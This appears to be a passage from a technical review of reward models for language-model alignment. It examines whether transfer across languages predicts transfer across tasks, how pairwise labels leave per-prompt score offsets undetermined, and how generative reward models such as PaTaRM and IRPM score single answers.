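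Su and colleagues respond by training a separate specialist for each subject, then training a single student on its own written judgements while the matching specialist corrects each judgement token by token. This raised average accuracy across eight benchmarks by a relative 4.60% to 5.55% over training on all subjects together, depending on which of two starting models was used. The method needs labelled data for each subject it covers, so it works around poor transfer between subjects.

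### The same labels in five languages

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, claim that the same reward models transfer across both languages and tasks, and attribute both to a single cause. They assembled about 86,000 English comparisons and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained one reward model per language from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and a second set from a Qwen model of the same size. The five reward models in each family therefore learned from the same judgements, unlike Wu and colleagues' reward models.

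The table gives pairwise accuracy for the Llama models on translated versions of RewardBench. In each cell, the first number is for the reward model trained on translations into the test language, and the second is for the one trained on English.

| Test language | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.1 → 86.3 | 67.3 → 69.3 | 88.0 → 89.3 | 65.5 → 72.4 | 75.0 → 79.3 |
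| Italian | 75.4 → 83.0 | 62.5 → 69.3 | 88.5 → 88.7 | 65.7 → 75.1 | 73.0 → 79.0 |
| Korean | 69.6 → 69.8 | 58.8 → 59.4 | 80.9 → 84.3 | 60.1 → 73.0 | 67.3 → 71.6 |
| Chinese | 68.7 → 54.7 | 59.9 → 64.0 | 81.2 → 82.6 | 52.6 → 79.3 | 65.6 → 70.2 |

The English reward model did better on average in every language. This also held for the Qwen models, where the advantage was 2.6 to 4.3 points. In both model families, about three quarters of the average advantage came from the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. The large exception was Chinese chat, where the English reward model performed close to chance.

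To explain the advantage, Hong and colleagues examined the models' internal representations. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages, took its final hidden state for each version (a long list of numbers), and stacked the five lists as the rows of a matrix. They then calculated how much of the matrix its largest singular value accounts for:

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\sigma_3+\sigma_4+\sigma_5}.$$

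Singular values measure how far the rows extend in different directions. If the five rows all point the same way, only σ₁ is above zero and *f* is 1. If they have equal length and are at right angles to each other, *f* is 0.2. The English reward model stayed closest to the starting model on this measure, while the Korean one moved furthest towards 1. Hong and colleagues conclude that English training preserves the starting model's representations and that this supports transfer across languages. They extend the claim to tasks because the English reward models did so well at reasoning even though all the models learned from the same comparisons.

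The measure *f* is hard to interpret. It keeps the content fixed and varies only the language, so a high value means that the model represents translations of a passage similarly. A reward model that gives an answer the same score in every language might well do this. But *f* doesn't test whether good and bad answers remain distinguishable, which is what matters for judging them.

The claim about tasks also requires that the training data contained no reasoning examples, but it probably contained some. Hong and colleagues had about 108,000 comparisons before setting aside a fifth of them, and 60,000 came from a synthetic, general-purpose collection. They don't report how many of these involved code or mathematics, but collections of this kind usually contain some. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled those 60,000 comparisons, and it scores 97.3% on the English reasoning test. The English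 Llama reward model's score of 95.5% seems more likely to come from learning ArmoRM's judgements of reasoning than from transfer from chat.

The other problem is translation. The English Llama model's reasoning accuracy dropped from 95.5% on the original test to between 72.4% and 79.3% on the translated ones, and ArmoRM's from 97.3% to between 73.6% and 78.5%, even though program code and equations should look nearly the same in every language. On *M-RewardBench*, by contrast, the best models lost little accuracy in reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's overall accuracy also varied little between languages there, whereas GPT-4o lost 6 to 15 points overall on Hong and colleagues' translations. The most likely explanation is that translation corrupted some of the code and mathematics in Hong and colleagues' tests.

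If translation corrupted the training data as well, the native-language reward models had worse examples to learn from. The five Llama models support this suspicion:

| Training language | Chinese chat | Chinese reasoning | English reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.7 | 79.3 | 95.5 |
| Spanish | 61.2 | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| Italian | 66.8 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
| Korean | 68.4 | 61.3 | 78.7 |
| Chinese | 68.7 | 52.6 | 86.6 |

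The reward model trained on Chinese was the second best at judging English reasoning and the worst at judging Chinese reasoning. If Chinese training had destroyed the representations needed to judge reasoning, the model should have failed in English too. It may instead have learned from accidental features of badly translated code, which appear in the Chinese test but not in the English one. This resembles Wu and colleagues' overfitting account, but their main experiment had no translated labels that could have been corrupted.

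The first two columns of the table are in exactly opposite orders, so the better a reward model was at Chinese reasoning, the worse it was at Chinese chat. The Qwen models show nearly the same pattern. But in Spanish, the English reward model was the best of the five Llama models in both categories. The reversal in Chinese may occur because some surface feature of the translations tends to mark the better answer in one category and the worse answer in the other. Whatever the reason, a single property, such as how well a model has preserved its representations, can't explain why the same change of training language helps with one kind of judgement and hurts the other.

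Much of the English advantage also disappears with a larger starting model. At 7 billion parameters, the Spanish reward model beat the English one on the Spanish test, both overall (81.0% against 80.1%) and in reasoning (78.4% against 73.3%). On the Italian test, the English reward model was still slightly ahead of the Italian one overall but behind it in reasoning. All five reward models of this size scored between 90.8% and 96.5% on the original English reasoning test. The translated comparisons evidently contained enough information about reasoning for the larger model to learn from.

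Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to improve a policy. They sampled four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Labels from the English reward model raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4o, by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. They worked better than labels from the native reward model in three of the four languages and equally well in Chinese. This supports transfer across languages but doesn't test transfer across tasks, because the prompts were general ones of the kind the reward models were trained on.

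### Learning from representations and learning from words

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer a cleaner comparison, because they know which subject each reward model learned from. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same starting models, on the same comparisons and with the same pairwise loss. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the representation *h*(*x*, *y*) of the whole prompt and answer, using a list of learned weights **u**:

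$$r_{\text{ex}}(x,y)=\mathbf{u}\cdot h(x,y).$$

An implicit reward model's score, with π_ref for the model before training, is

$$r_{\text{im}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

To see how differently these learn, suppose that training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the representations alone. One step on a pair with preferred answer *y*_w and rejected answer *y*_l then changes the explicit score of some other answer *y*′ to a prompt *x*′ by

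$$\Delta r_{\text{ex}}(x',y') = \eta\, c\; h(x',y')\cdot\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big),$$

where *c* is positive and is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The score rises if the representation of the new answer is more like that of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The words themselves matter only through the representation. If the starting model represents "certainly" and "sure" similarly, teaching the reward model to favour one will also teach it to favour the other.

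For an implicit reward model, the simplest case is an answer of one token. The last layer holds a separate list of weights **U**_y for every token *y* in the vocabulary, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(**U**_y · *h*(*x*)). When the loss takes the difference between two scores, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels:

$$r_{\text{im}}(x,y_w)-r_{\text{im}}(x,y_l)=\beta\big[(\mathbf{U}_{y_w}-\mathbf{U}^0_{y_w})-(\mathbf{U}_{y_l}-\mathbf{U}^0_{y_l})\big]\cdot h(x),$$

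where **U**⁰ denotes the weights before training. Only the weights for the two tokens in the pair change. If "sure" beats "never" in training, the reward model learns nothing about "absolutely" and "nope". Their scores start equal and stay equal, so the model can only guess between them, however similar their meanings are to those of the training words.

With longer answers, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance. Raising the probability of "sure" leaves less for alternatives such as "absolutely", and lowering the probability of "never" leaves more for "nope". Razin and colleagues tested this with a small set of handwritten replies agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank the original replies perfectly. On replies that used different words for agreement and disagreement, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit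 models were right about 2% of the time. The researchers trained all the layers in this experiment, so the effect doesn't depend on the simplification used in the derivation. They also rejected the explanation that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

In the realistic experiments, Razin and colleagues used six starting models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 mathematical comparisons from the RewardMATH dataset. They tested both sets on chat, mathematics and code, and on versions of the chat test with every answer paraphrased or translated. Accuracies are percentages averaged over the six starting models.

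| Test | Chat-trained, explicit | Chat-trained, implicit | Maths-trained, explicit | Maths-trained, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Chat, answers in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Chat, answers in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
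| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Each test has only 200 comparisons, so differences of a few points mean little. Among the chat-trained models, the explicit ones were more accurate by about eleven points on paraphrases and by four on translations. Paraphrase and translation had different effects, although Razin and colleagues group them together as changes of wording. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for both kinds of model, while translation lowered it by about ten points for the explicit models and only about three for the implicit ones. The explicit models remained more accurate after translation mostly because they started much higher.

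The smaller loss for implicit models is surprising if they rely on particular words, since French shares few words with English. But Razin and colleagues told the paraphrasing model to avoid the original wording as far as possible, whereas a translation keeps names, numbers, formatting and sometimes length. They also left the prompts in English, so the test measures whether a reward model can judge a French answer to an English question. This is easier to set up than a full change of language and may not have the same effect.

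The advantage reversed on new subjects. Implicit models trained on chat beat explicit ones by 22 points on one mathematics test and by eight on code, though the two tied on the other mathematics test. Razin and colleagues leave the cause open. It is unlikely to be better judgement of mathematics, because a real ability to recognise valid solutions should show up on both tests. Implicit models trained on chat even outscored those trained on mathematics on the RewardBench mathematics test, by 73.7% to 51.5%. The result must depend heavily on how the right and wrong solutions in that test are written.

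The maths-trained explicit models are the clearest case of one kind of transfer without the other. They ranked 98.8% of pairs correctly on mathematics from a different dataset, so they had learned more than the wording of their training examples. On chat they did no better than guessing, whether the answers were in English or translated. A thousand narrow examples may have been too few to teach anything more general. The chat-trained explicit models had twice as many examples, on much more varied subjects, but were still at chance on one of the two mathematics tests. They did well on code, though, with about the same accuracy as on chat, so a change of subject doesn't always reduce accuracy.

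In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that implicit reward models can help improve policies in other languages, which one might not expect given how these models learn. They took a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO in English and used its implicit reward to compare answers in other languages. They gave the reward model each instruction in English and the answers in the other language. They then trained the model on these comparisons and repeated the process. After two rounds, win rates had risen by an average of 12.72% across the training languages, or 5.97% on a version of the measure that adjusts for longer answers.

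The two sets of results are compatible. Razin and colleagues' implicit models still ranked more than 61% of French and Spanish answers correctly, and comparisons that are right somewhat more often than chance can improve a policy. Keeping the instructions in English probably helped too, because the preferences came from English training. More than half of the improvement disappeared after the adjustment for length, so part of what transferred to the other languages may have been a preference for longer answers. Yang and colleagues' results show that an implicit reward can be useful in a new language without being especially accurate there, but they don't show whether it would be useful on new subjects.

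### Does one kind of transfer predict the other?

Razin and colleagues' formula for explicit reward models helps to explain why the two kinds of transfer can come apart. If the weights **u** start near zero and training changes only the last layer, they end up as a weighted sum of differences between preferred and rejected answers in the training data. The reward model ranks a new pair correctly when

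$$\big(h(x',y'_w)-h(x',y'_l)\big)\cdot\sum_i c_i\,\big(h(x_i,y_{w,i})-h(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)>0,$$

with every *c*_i positive. In other words, the difference between the good and the bad answer in the new pair has to point in broadly the same direction as the differences in the training data.

Transfer to a new language requires the starting model to represent the difference between two answers in much the same way after translation. A model pretrained on many languages may do this, regardless of what the labels were about. Transfer to a new subject requires the model to represent, for example, the difference between a valid and an invalid proof much as it represents the difference between a helpful and an unhelpful reply. A starting model could represent Spanish and English almost identically without having any general direction for quality. Preserving its representations during training can't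 create a connection between subjects that the starting model lacks. So even if Hong and colleagues are right that preserved representations help with both kinds of transfer, a reward model that has one kind won't necessarily have the other.

Of the two kinds of reward model that Razin and colleagues compared, the one that was more accurate in other languages was less accurate on other tasks. Chat-trained explicit models were four points more accurate than implicit models on translated answers, but ten points less accurate on average over the three tests of mathematics and code. This doesn't establish a trade-off, because the comparison covers only two designs and the result for new subjects depends on which mathematics test one trusts. It does show that choosing a reward model for its accuracy in other languages could mean choosing the less accurate one for other subjects.

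A survey of existing reward models wouldn't show whether transfer across languages comes with transfer across tasks. Models with high scores in other languages would probably also have high scores in other subjects, but larger models with better pretraining tend to do well on most tests. Most general-purpose reward models are also trained on labels from several subjects, so high scores across subjects needn't involve any transfer. An informative study would compare reward models that share a starting model and have training data from one known subject.

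On present evidence, a reward model's success in a new language doesn't reliably predict its success in a new subject. A reward model trained on English chat will probably be useful for Spanish chat if its starting model knows Spanish well, but its accuracy on mathematics has to be measured separately in either language. Failure in a new language is a somewhat better predictor. A reward model that can't judge Kazakh chat because its starting model barely knows Kazakh will probably also struggle with Kazakh legal advice, although it may still manage mathematics, where much of the answer is in symbols.

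## From pairwise comparisons to scores for single answers

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons between two answers and then use it to score one answer at a time. This transfer is less demanding than it looks, because the central steps of RLHF only compare the scores of answers to the same prompt. But knowing that one answer beats another doesn't settle whether either is any good, so problems arise when someone compares scores across prompts, and perhaps when a policy can choose which language to answer in.

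### What comparisons leave open

Take any reward model *r* and any function *c*(*x*) that depends on the prompt alone, and let *r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*). For any two answers to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_w)-r'(x,y_l)=\big[r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so *r* and *r*′ have the same loss on every pair. They also have the same pairwise accuracy, and we cannot choose between them using pairwise labels, however many we collect.

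Conversely, suppose two reward models give the same preference probability to every pair of answers to a prompt. Since σ is strictly increasing, they must also give every pair the same score difference, so the gap between the two models' scores is the same for every answer to that prompt. Comparisons can therefore determine the scores for a prompt up to an additive constant, the prompt offset.

In the example below, the reward model ranks the answers to both prompts correctly.

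| | Better answer | Worse answer | Pairwise loss | Accepted with a cut-off at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 5 | 4 | 0.31 | both |
| Prompt B | −1 | −2 | 0.31 | neither |
| Prompt B, with 6 added | 5 | 4 | 0.31 | both |

The answers to prompt B may both be poor or both be excellent, and the labels are consistent with either case. But a cut-off at zero rejects both in the first case and accepts both in the second.

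In an explicit reward model, the offset is a by-product of training. The score is **u** · *h*(*x*, *y*), and the pairwise loss adjusts the weights **u** only to get the differences between answers' scores right. Whatever the answers to a prompt have in common, such as their language or subject, also affects their scores, but the loss does not correct this effect.

Comparisons only loosely determine how far apart two answers' scores are. If labellers prefer one answer 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when its score is 1 higher than the other's, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and the loss on a single label keeps falling as the difference in scores grows. The size of the difference therefore depends on when training stops and what the model has learned from other pairs.

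### Which uses need comparable scores

Best-of-*n* picks the highest-scoring answer to a prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to that prompt doesn't change which one it picks. It also doesn't change the DPO training pairs that developers build from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

In reinforcement learning, the offset drops out of the average update. Because a policy's probabilities for all possible answers sum to one,

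$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)+c(x)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]+c(x)\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x),$$

and the last term is zero. With a finite number of samples, a large offset would still make the updates noisier, so training algorithms subtract a baseline. PPO usually subtracts a learned estimate of the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative, samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts their average score, which removes the offset exactly.

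A developer who keeps the best answer to each prompt as new training data doesn't need scores that are comparable across prompts, but one who keeps every answer above a fixed cut-off does. In the example, the second developer would keep two answers to prompt A and none to prompt B. A safety filter with one cut-off has the same weakness, as does comparing average reward between subjects or languages. Tracking the average reward on a fixed set of prompts is safe because the offsets are the same each time.

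There is an intermediate case. Suppose the reward model adds a constant *b* to every answer written in a particular language, whatever the language of the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt can now have different offsets. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy's odds of answering in language 1 and not language 2 are multiplied by

$$\exp\!\big((b_1-b_2)/\beta\big)$$

compared with its odds if there were no such offset. With β = 0.1 and a difference of 1, this factor is about 22,000. A policy that would otherwise answer an English prompt in Hindi once in 10,000 times would do so about 69% of the time. Real training would stop well short of this, and a reward model might mark down answers in the wrong language by more than the offset. But nothing in the algorithm cancels an offset of this kind.

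### Scores that shift with the language

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores vary between languages when the content stays the same. RewardBench and its translations in *M-RewardBench* provided the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. Four of the eight evaluators were reward models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The other four were language models that rated each answer from 1 to 5, with instructions in the language of the answer.

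All eight models' average scores varied by language. The language-model judges' average ratings ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. The reward models gave their highest scores in Greek, followed by Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi, and their lowest in English. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.81 for the reward models and a weaker one for the judges. None of the languages is low-resource by the study's own classification, which rates Hindi, Arabic and Persian as high-resource and the rest as high or medium.

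To see how this would affect a filter, Zhou and colleagues used the median score for each evaluator and category as a single cut-off for all languages, then calculated the share of answers above it in each language. For the reward models, the gap between the highest and lowest shares was 20 percentage points in reasoning, 34 in chat, 37 in safety and 43 in the harder chat category. Even among languages where pairwise accuracy exceeded 95%, the shares differed by up to 34 points.

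When Skywork-LLaMA-8B, one of the reward models, was used as a filter, 23% of the English safety answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the model correctly scored an answer that challenged the premise above one that accepted it in both languages. But the answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English, which failed the filter, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, which passed.

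Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern in safety and harder chat, with gaps of 14 to 33 points.

Zhou and colleagues call these shifts invisible to pairwise accuracy. That would be true of a pure offset, as argued above, but their figures suggest that the shifts involve more than an offset. Many individual accuracies were above 90%, but only one of the eight evaluators averaged above 90%, and the other seven averaged between 80.0% and 88.5%, with ties counted as correct. The reward models were also less accurate in the languages where they gave the highest scores, averaging 82.5% on chat and safety in the four highest-scoring languages and 89.1% in the four lowest-scoring ones. Across all 23 languages, the rank correlation between accuracy and average score is −0.73, almost as strong as the correlation with the amount of web text.

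This matters because Zhou and colleagues analysed scores only for the rejected answer in each pair. If a reward model is worse at detecting faults in Hebrew answers, bad Hebrew answers will score too high, even if good ones do not. Son and colleagues' finding that evaluators score good and bad answers more similarly in low-resource languages fits this explanation. The spread of the reward models' scores also fits, as it was widest in English and narrowest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. Translation errors may also have obscured some of the faults, since Gureja and colleagues mostly used machine translation for the benchmark, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as professionally translated. Scoring the preferred answers would help to separate the two explanations, because an offset should raise the scores of good and bad answers alike, while weaker fault detection should bring them closer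 together.

Whatever the cause, most of the gap between languages comes from a difference in average scores. When Zhou and colleagues subtracted each language's average from its scores, the mean gap in acceptance rates fell from 33.4 to 11.6 points. Some of the remaining gap came from differences in how widely the scores were spread. Of the remaining variation in scores, 18.8% came from particular answers scoring unusually high or low in particular languages, which adjusting all of a language's scores by a constant cannot correct.

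They then tested whether evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. For the reward models, they measured uncertainty by how improbable an answer was according to the underlying language model, summing the negative log-probabilities of all its tokens. Averaged over the models and categories, scores were higher in languages with higher uncertainty, with a rank correlation of 0.81. For single combinations of model and category, the correlation averaged only 0.38, and in reasoning it was negative for two of the four models. Measures that don't use token probabilities, such as disagreement between repeated judgements, gave correlations of 0.43 to 0.73.

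Uncertainty does not explain the whole shift. In 15 of the 16 combinations, language still helped predict the scores after controlling for uncertainty. Within a single language, three of the four reward models also tended to give less predictable answers lower scores in both chat categories. If uncertainty alone raised scores, those answers should have scored higher.

The main measure of uncertainty is questionable. Zhou and colleagues report both the total uncertainty and the average per token for only one model, and its average was nearly the same in each language, between 31.6 and 34.0. The total was therefore almost proportional to the number of tokens, so a preference for answers with more tokens could produce the same correlation. The averages also look too high to be correct. Choosing at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give 11.8 per token, and a working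 language model should have a much lower average.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that RLHF could reward a policy for switching languages, but they did not train a policy to test this. Their main experiment always paired a prompt with an answer in the same language, so it can't show whether the scores depend on the prompt's language or the answer's. If they depend on the prompt's, the difference in scores between languages is an ordinary prompt offset and cancels during training. Testing the conjecture would require scoring answers in several languages to the same prompt.

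### From good-or-bad labels to rankings

Wu and colleagues made the opposite change of format in their summarisation experiment. They trained reward models on single summaries labelled as good or bad, then used the models to rank 64 summaries of the same article.

Pointwise labels do fix the offset. The loss is lowest when σ(*r*) equals the probability that a labeller would call the answer good, so a score of zero means an even chance for any prompt. But success at classifying answers doesn't guarantee success at ranking them. The score can be split into two parts,

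$$r(x,y)=a(x)+d(x,y),$$

where *a*(*x*) is the average score of the answers to a prompt and *d*(*x*, *y*) is how far a particular answer is above or below it. A reward model could classify summaries better than chance just by learning which articles are easy to summarise. This would give it a useful *a*(*x*), but only *d*(*x*, *y*) helps to choose between summaries of one article. Conversely, a reward model that scores every good summary at 3 and every bad one at 1 would classify them all as good and still rank them perfectly.

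Good-or-bad labels also give only coarse information about which answers are best. The reward model has to infer which of several good summaries is best from the probability that a labeller would call each one good. That probability is higher for a summary that nearly every labeller would accept than for a borderline one.

The English reward model was only modestly better at classifying summaries than always guessing the more common label, yet using it to choose the highest-scoring of 64 summaries of each article still improved English summaries. The model must have learned something about the differences between summaries of the same article, because knowing only which articles are easy wouldn't have helped it choose among them. Wu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on pairwise comparisons of the same summaries, so their results don't show whether comparisons would have worked better.

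### Training generative models to score single answers

An explicit reward model scores each answer, even when it is trained on comparisons. A generative reward model that compares answers produces only a choice between two, so using it in reinforcement learning requires turning many choices into scores. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgements. Two recent methods use comparisons as labels to train generative models to score answers one at a time.

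Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, have the model judge the preferred and rejected answers separately, several times each. Every judgement lists criteria suited to the prompt, assesses the answer against them and ends with a score out of ten. A judgement of the preferred answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average:

$$R_i=\begin{cases} f(s_i^{w}-\bar{s}^{\,l}) & \text{if } s_i^{w}>\bar{s}^{\,l},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

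Here *s*ᵢʷ is the score that the *i*-th judgement gives the preferred answer, and *s̄*ˡ is the rejected answer's average score. In one version, *f* is 1.2 for a margin of up to two points and 1.4 for a larger one. Suppose four judgements give the preferred answer scores of 8, 7, 6 and 3, and the rejected answer averages 5. The four judgements earn rewards of 1.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 0. Judgements of the rejected answer are rewarded in the same way if their scores are below the preferred answer's average, which is 6. GRPO then raises the probability of the kinds of judgement that earned more reward.

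Adding a constant to all eight scores would leave every reward unchanged, so this method can't learn prompt offsets from comparisons either, and something else has to anchor the scores. Jian and colleagues supply written criteria that describe, for example, what deserves an 8 or a 3. Before reinforcement learning, they also train the model to imitate scored judgements written by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They claim to need no explicit ratings, which is true only of human ratings.

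The scores also moved during reinforcement learning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average for preferred answers fell from 7.8 to 6.7, and the average for rejected answers fell from 4.5 to 2.0. Jian and colleagues conclude from this that training does not simply inflate the scores. With these averages, a cut-off of 7 would have accepted a typical preferred answer at the start of training and rejected it at the end, even though the model had become better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones.

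The table compares PaTaRM with ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models trained on the same comparisons. The first two columns show pairwise accuracy. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small errors and ignores differences in style. The last two columns show win rates against GPT-4.1-nano on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, when each reward model selects one of eight answers from the named policy. All figures are percentages.

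| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best of 8, Qwen3-4B | Best of 8, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | – | 14.2 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reward training | 78.1 | 71.0 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 14.7 | 59.9 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 20.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reward training | 81.9 | 73.2 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 15.7 | 60.3 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 20.3 | 61.2 |

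The Bradley-Terry models were more accurate on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench they did slightly worse than the models they started from. On AlpacaEval, they were barely better than chance at choosing among Qwen3-4B's answers, while PaTaRM raised the win rate by about six points. The two methods were much closer with GPT-4o-mini's answers. We can't credit PaTaRM's advantage to the form of its scores alone, because it also writes out its reasoning and learned from a larger model's judgements.

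Reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy's average score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 40.1% to 49.2%. A Skywork reward model raised it to 46.7%. Jian and colleagues left this kind of request out of PaTaRM's training but gave the model written criteria for judging it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, which already scored 89.0%, gained much less, reaching 90.9% with PaTaRM and 89.8% with Skywork.

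PaTaRM could also compare two answers directly without further training. On RewardBench, this was more accurate than scoring them separately (87.0% vs. 84.3% for the smaller model, 89.7% vs. 87.2% for the larger). Its ability to judge answers evidently carries over from scoring to direct comparison.

Another test suggests that PaTaRM learned much of this judgement before it was trained on comparisons. When Jian and colleagues flipped half of the preference labels at random, which leaves no information in them, the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped and then partly recovered. The researchers think PaTaRM retained rankings it had learned in the imitation stage.

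Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, begin with the Bradley-Terry formula. A generative model's score for an answer varies from one judgement to the next, so they define the preference probability as an average over those variations:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s^{w}-s^{l})\big].$$

They estimate this by sampling several judgements of each answer and comparing every score for one with every score for the other. Using the estimate directly as a reward made training collapse, because the model could keep increasing its reward by pushing the scores further apart, even when they were already in the correct order. The most successful version gives a judgement +1 if its score is on the correct side of the other answer's average by a set margin, and −1 otherwise. The margin is zero when labellers called the preferred answer "better" and one when they called it "much better".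 The margin thus uses the strength of the preference, which developers commonly discard.

Song and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model averaged 71.6% across RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. IRPM averaged 77.1%, and a generative model that compares pairs averaged 77.7%. Qwen3-32B averaged about 72.9% with no reward training.

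A drawback of scoring answers separately is that two answers can tie. IRPM gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging two judgements of each answer reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. With eight judgements, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 81.4%.

The main benefit of scoring answers singly is speed. For eight answers to a prompt, IRPM makes eight judgements, while RRM, a generative model that compares pairs, makes 32. Reinforcement learning with IRPM raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 47.9% to 54.0%, a better result than with RRM. Averaging four judgements of each answer raised accuracy to 56.6%.

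Song and colleagues describe IRPM's scores as comparable across sets of candidate answers, but their argument supports this only when the sets answer the same prompt. As with PaTaRM, adding a constant to every score for a prompt would leave the rewards unchanged, and all their benchmark comparisons are between answers to the same prompt.

Training on both formats may also help. Song and colleagues report that J1, a generative judge that learns to compare pairs and to score single answers, beat its pairwise baseline by 2.6 points across the same four benchmarks.

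In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model, which scores answers separately, and a generative one, which compares them, to judge text, images and video. On the seven types of task that both attempted, the Bradley-Terry model averaged 74.5% accuracy and the generative model 69.7%. This is weak evidence about which format is better, because the two models had different starting points and the generative one trained on about 3% of the data. When labellers could also call a pair a tie, the averages were 64.8% and 60.2%. The Bradley-Terry model had a further advantage in this test, because Jin and colleagues chose the threshold for counting its scores as tied that gave the highest accuracy.

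### How the choice of comparisons affects the scores

Pairwise labels determine the difference in score between two answers only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Labellers never compare answers to different prompts, so the labels leave the prompt offset undetermined. If labellers also compare Hindi answers only with Hindi answers, and English only with English, the labels don't determine the difference in score between a Hindi answer and an English one, even for the same prompt. The reward model will still produce a difference, but it comes from the model's representations, not from anyone's preference.

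Scores can depend on the choice of pairs even when every answer is connected to every other. Suppose labellers fall into three equal groups. The first ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the dataset contains only comparisons of A with B and B with C, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for A, B and C are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. These scores imply that 80% of labellers prefer A to C, but only a third do. If the dataset contains only comparisons of B with C and C with A, the order becomes B, C, A. If it contains equal numbers of all three comparisons, the scores are equal.

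Real disagreements are rarely this simple, but the same thing can happen whenever people weigh qualities differently, such as when some care most about accuracy and others about tone. The reward model's scores then depend partly on which answers the developers chose to pair for comparison.

The experiments suggest that the choice matters in practice. Song and colleagues removed the pairs in which labellers saw little difference between the answers, and average accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 70.7% to 72.9%. In Jian and colleagues' best-of-eight test, the 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model improved AlpacaEval win rates by two points when choosing among GPT-4o-mini's answers, but by less than half a point with Qwen3-4B's. A reward model that separates one policy's good and bad answers may do much worse with another's. Reinforcement learning makes this harder to control,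 because the policy's answers change as it learns.

### What this step can explain about RLHF

The change from pairwise labels to single scores explains little of RLHF's success, because a reward model can improve a policy without measuring how good an answer is in absolute terms. Best-of-*n* only requires the reward model to identify the better of two answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning also uses differences between answers to the same prompt, but the size of those differences matters as well as which answer scores higher.

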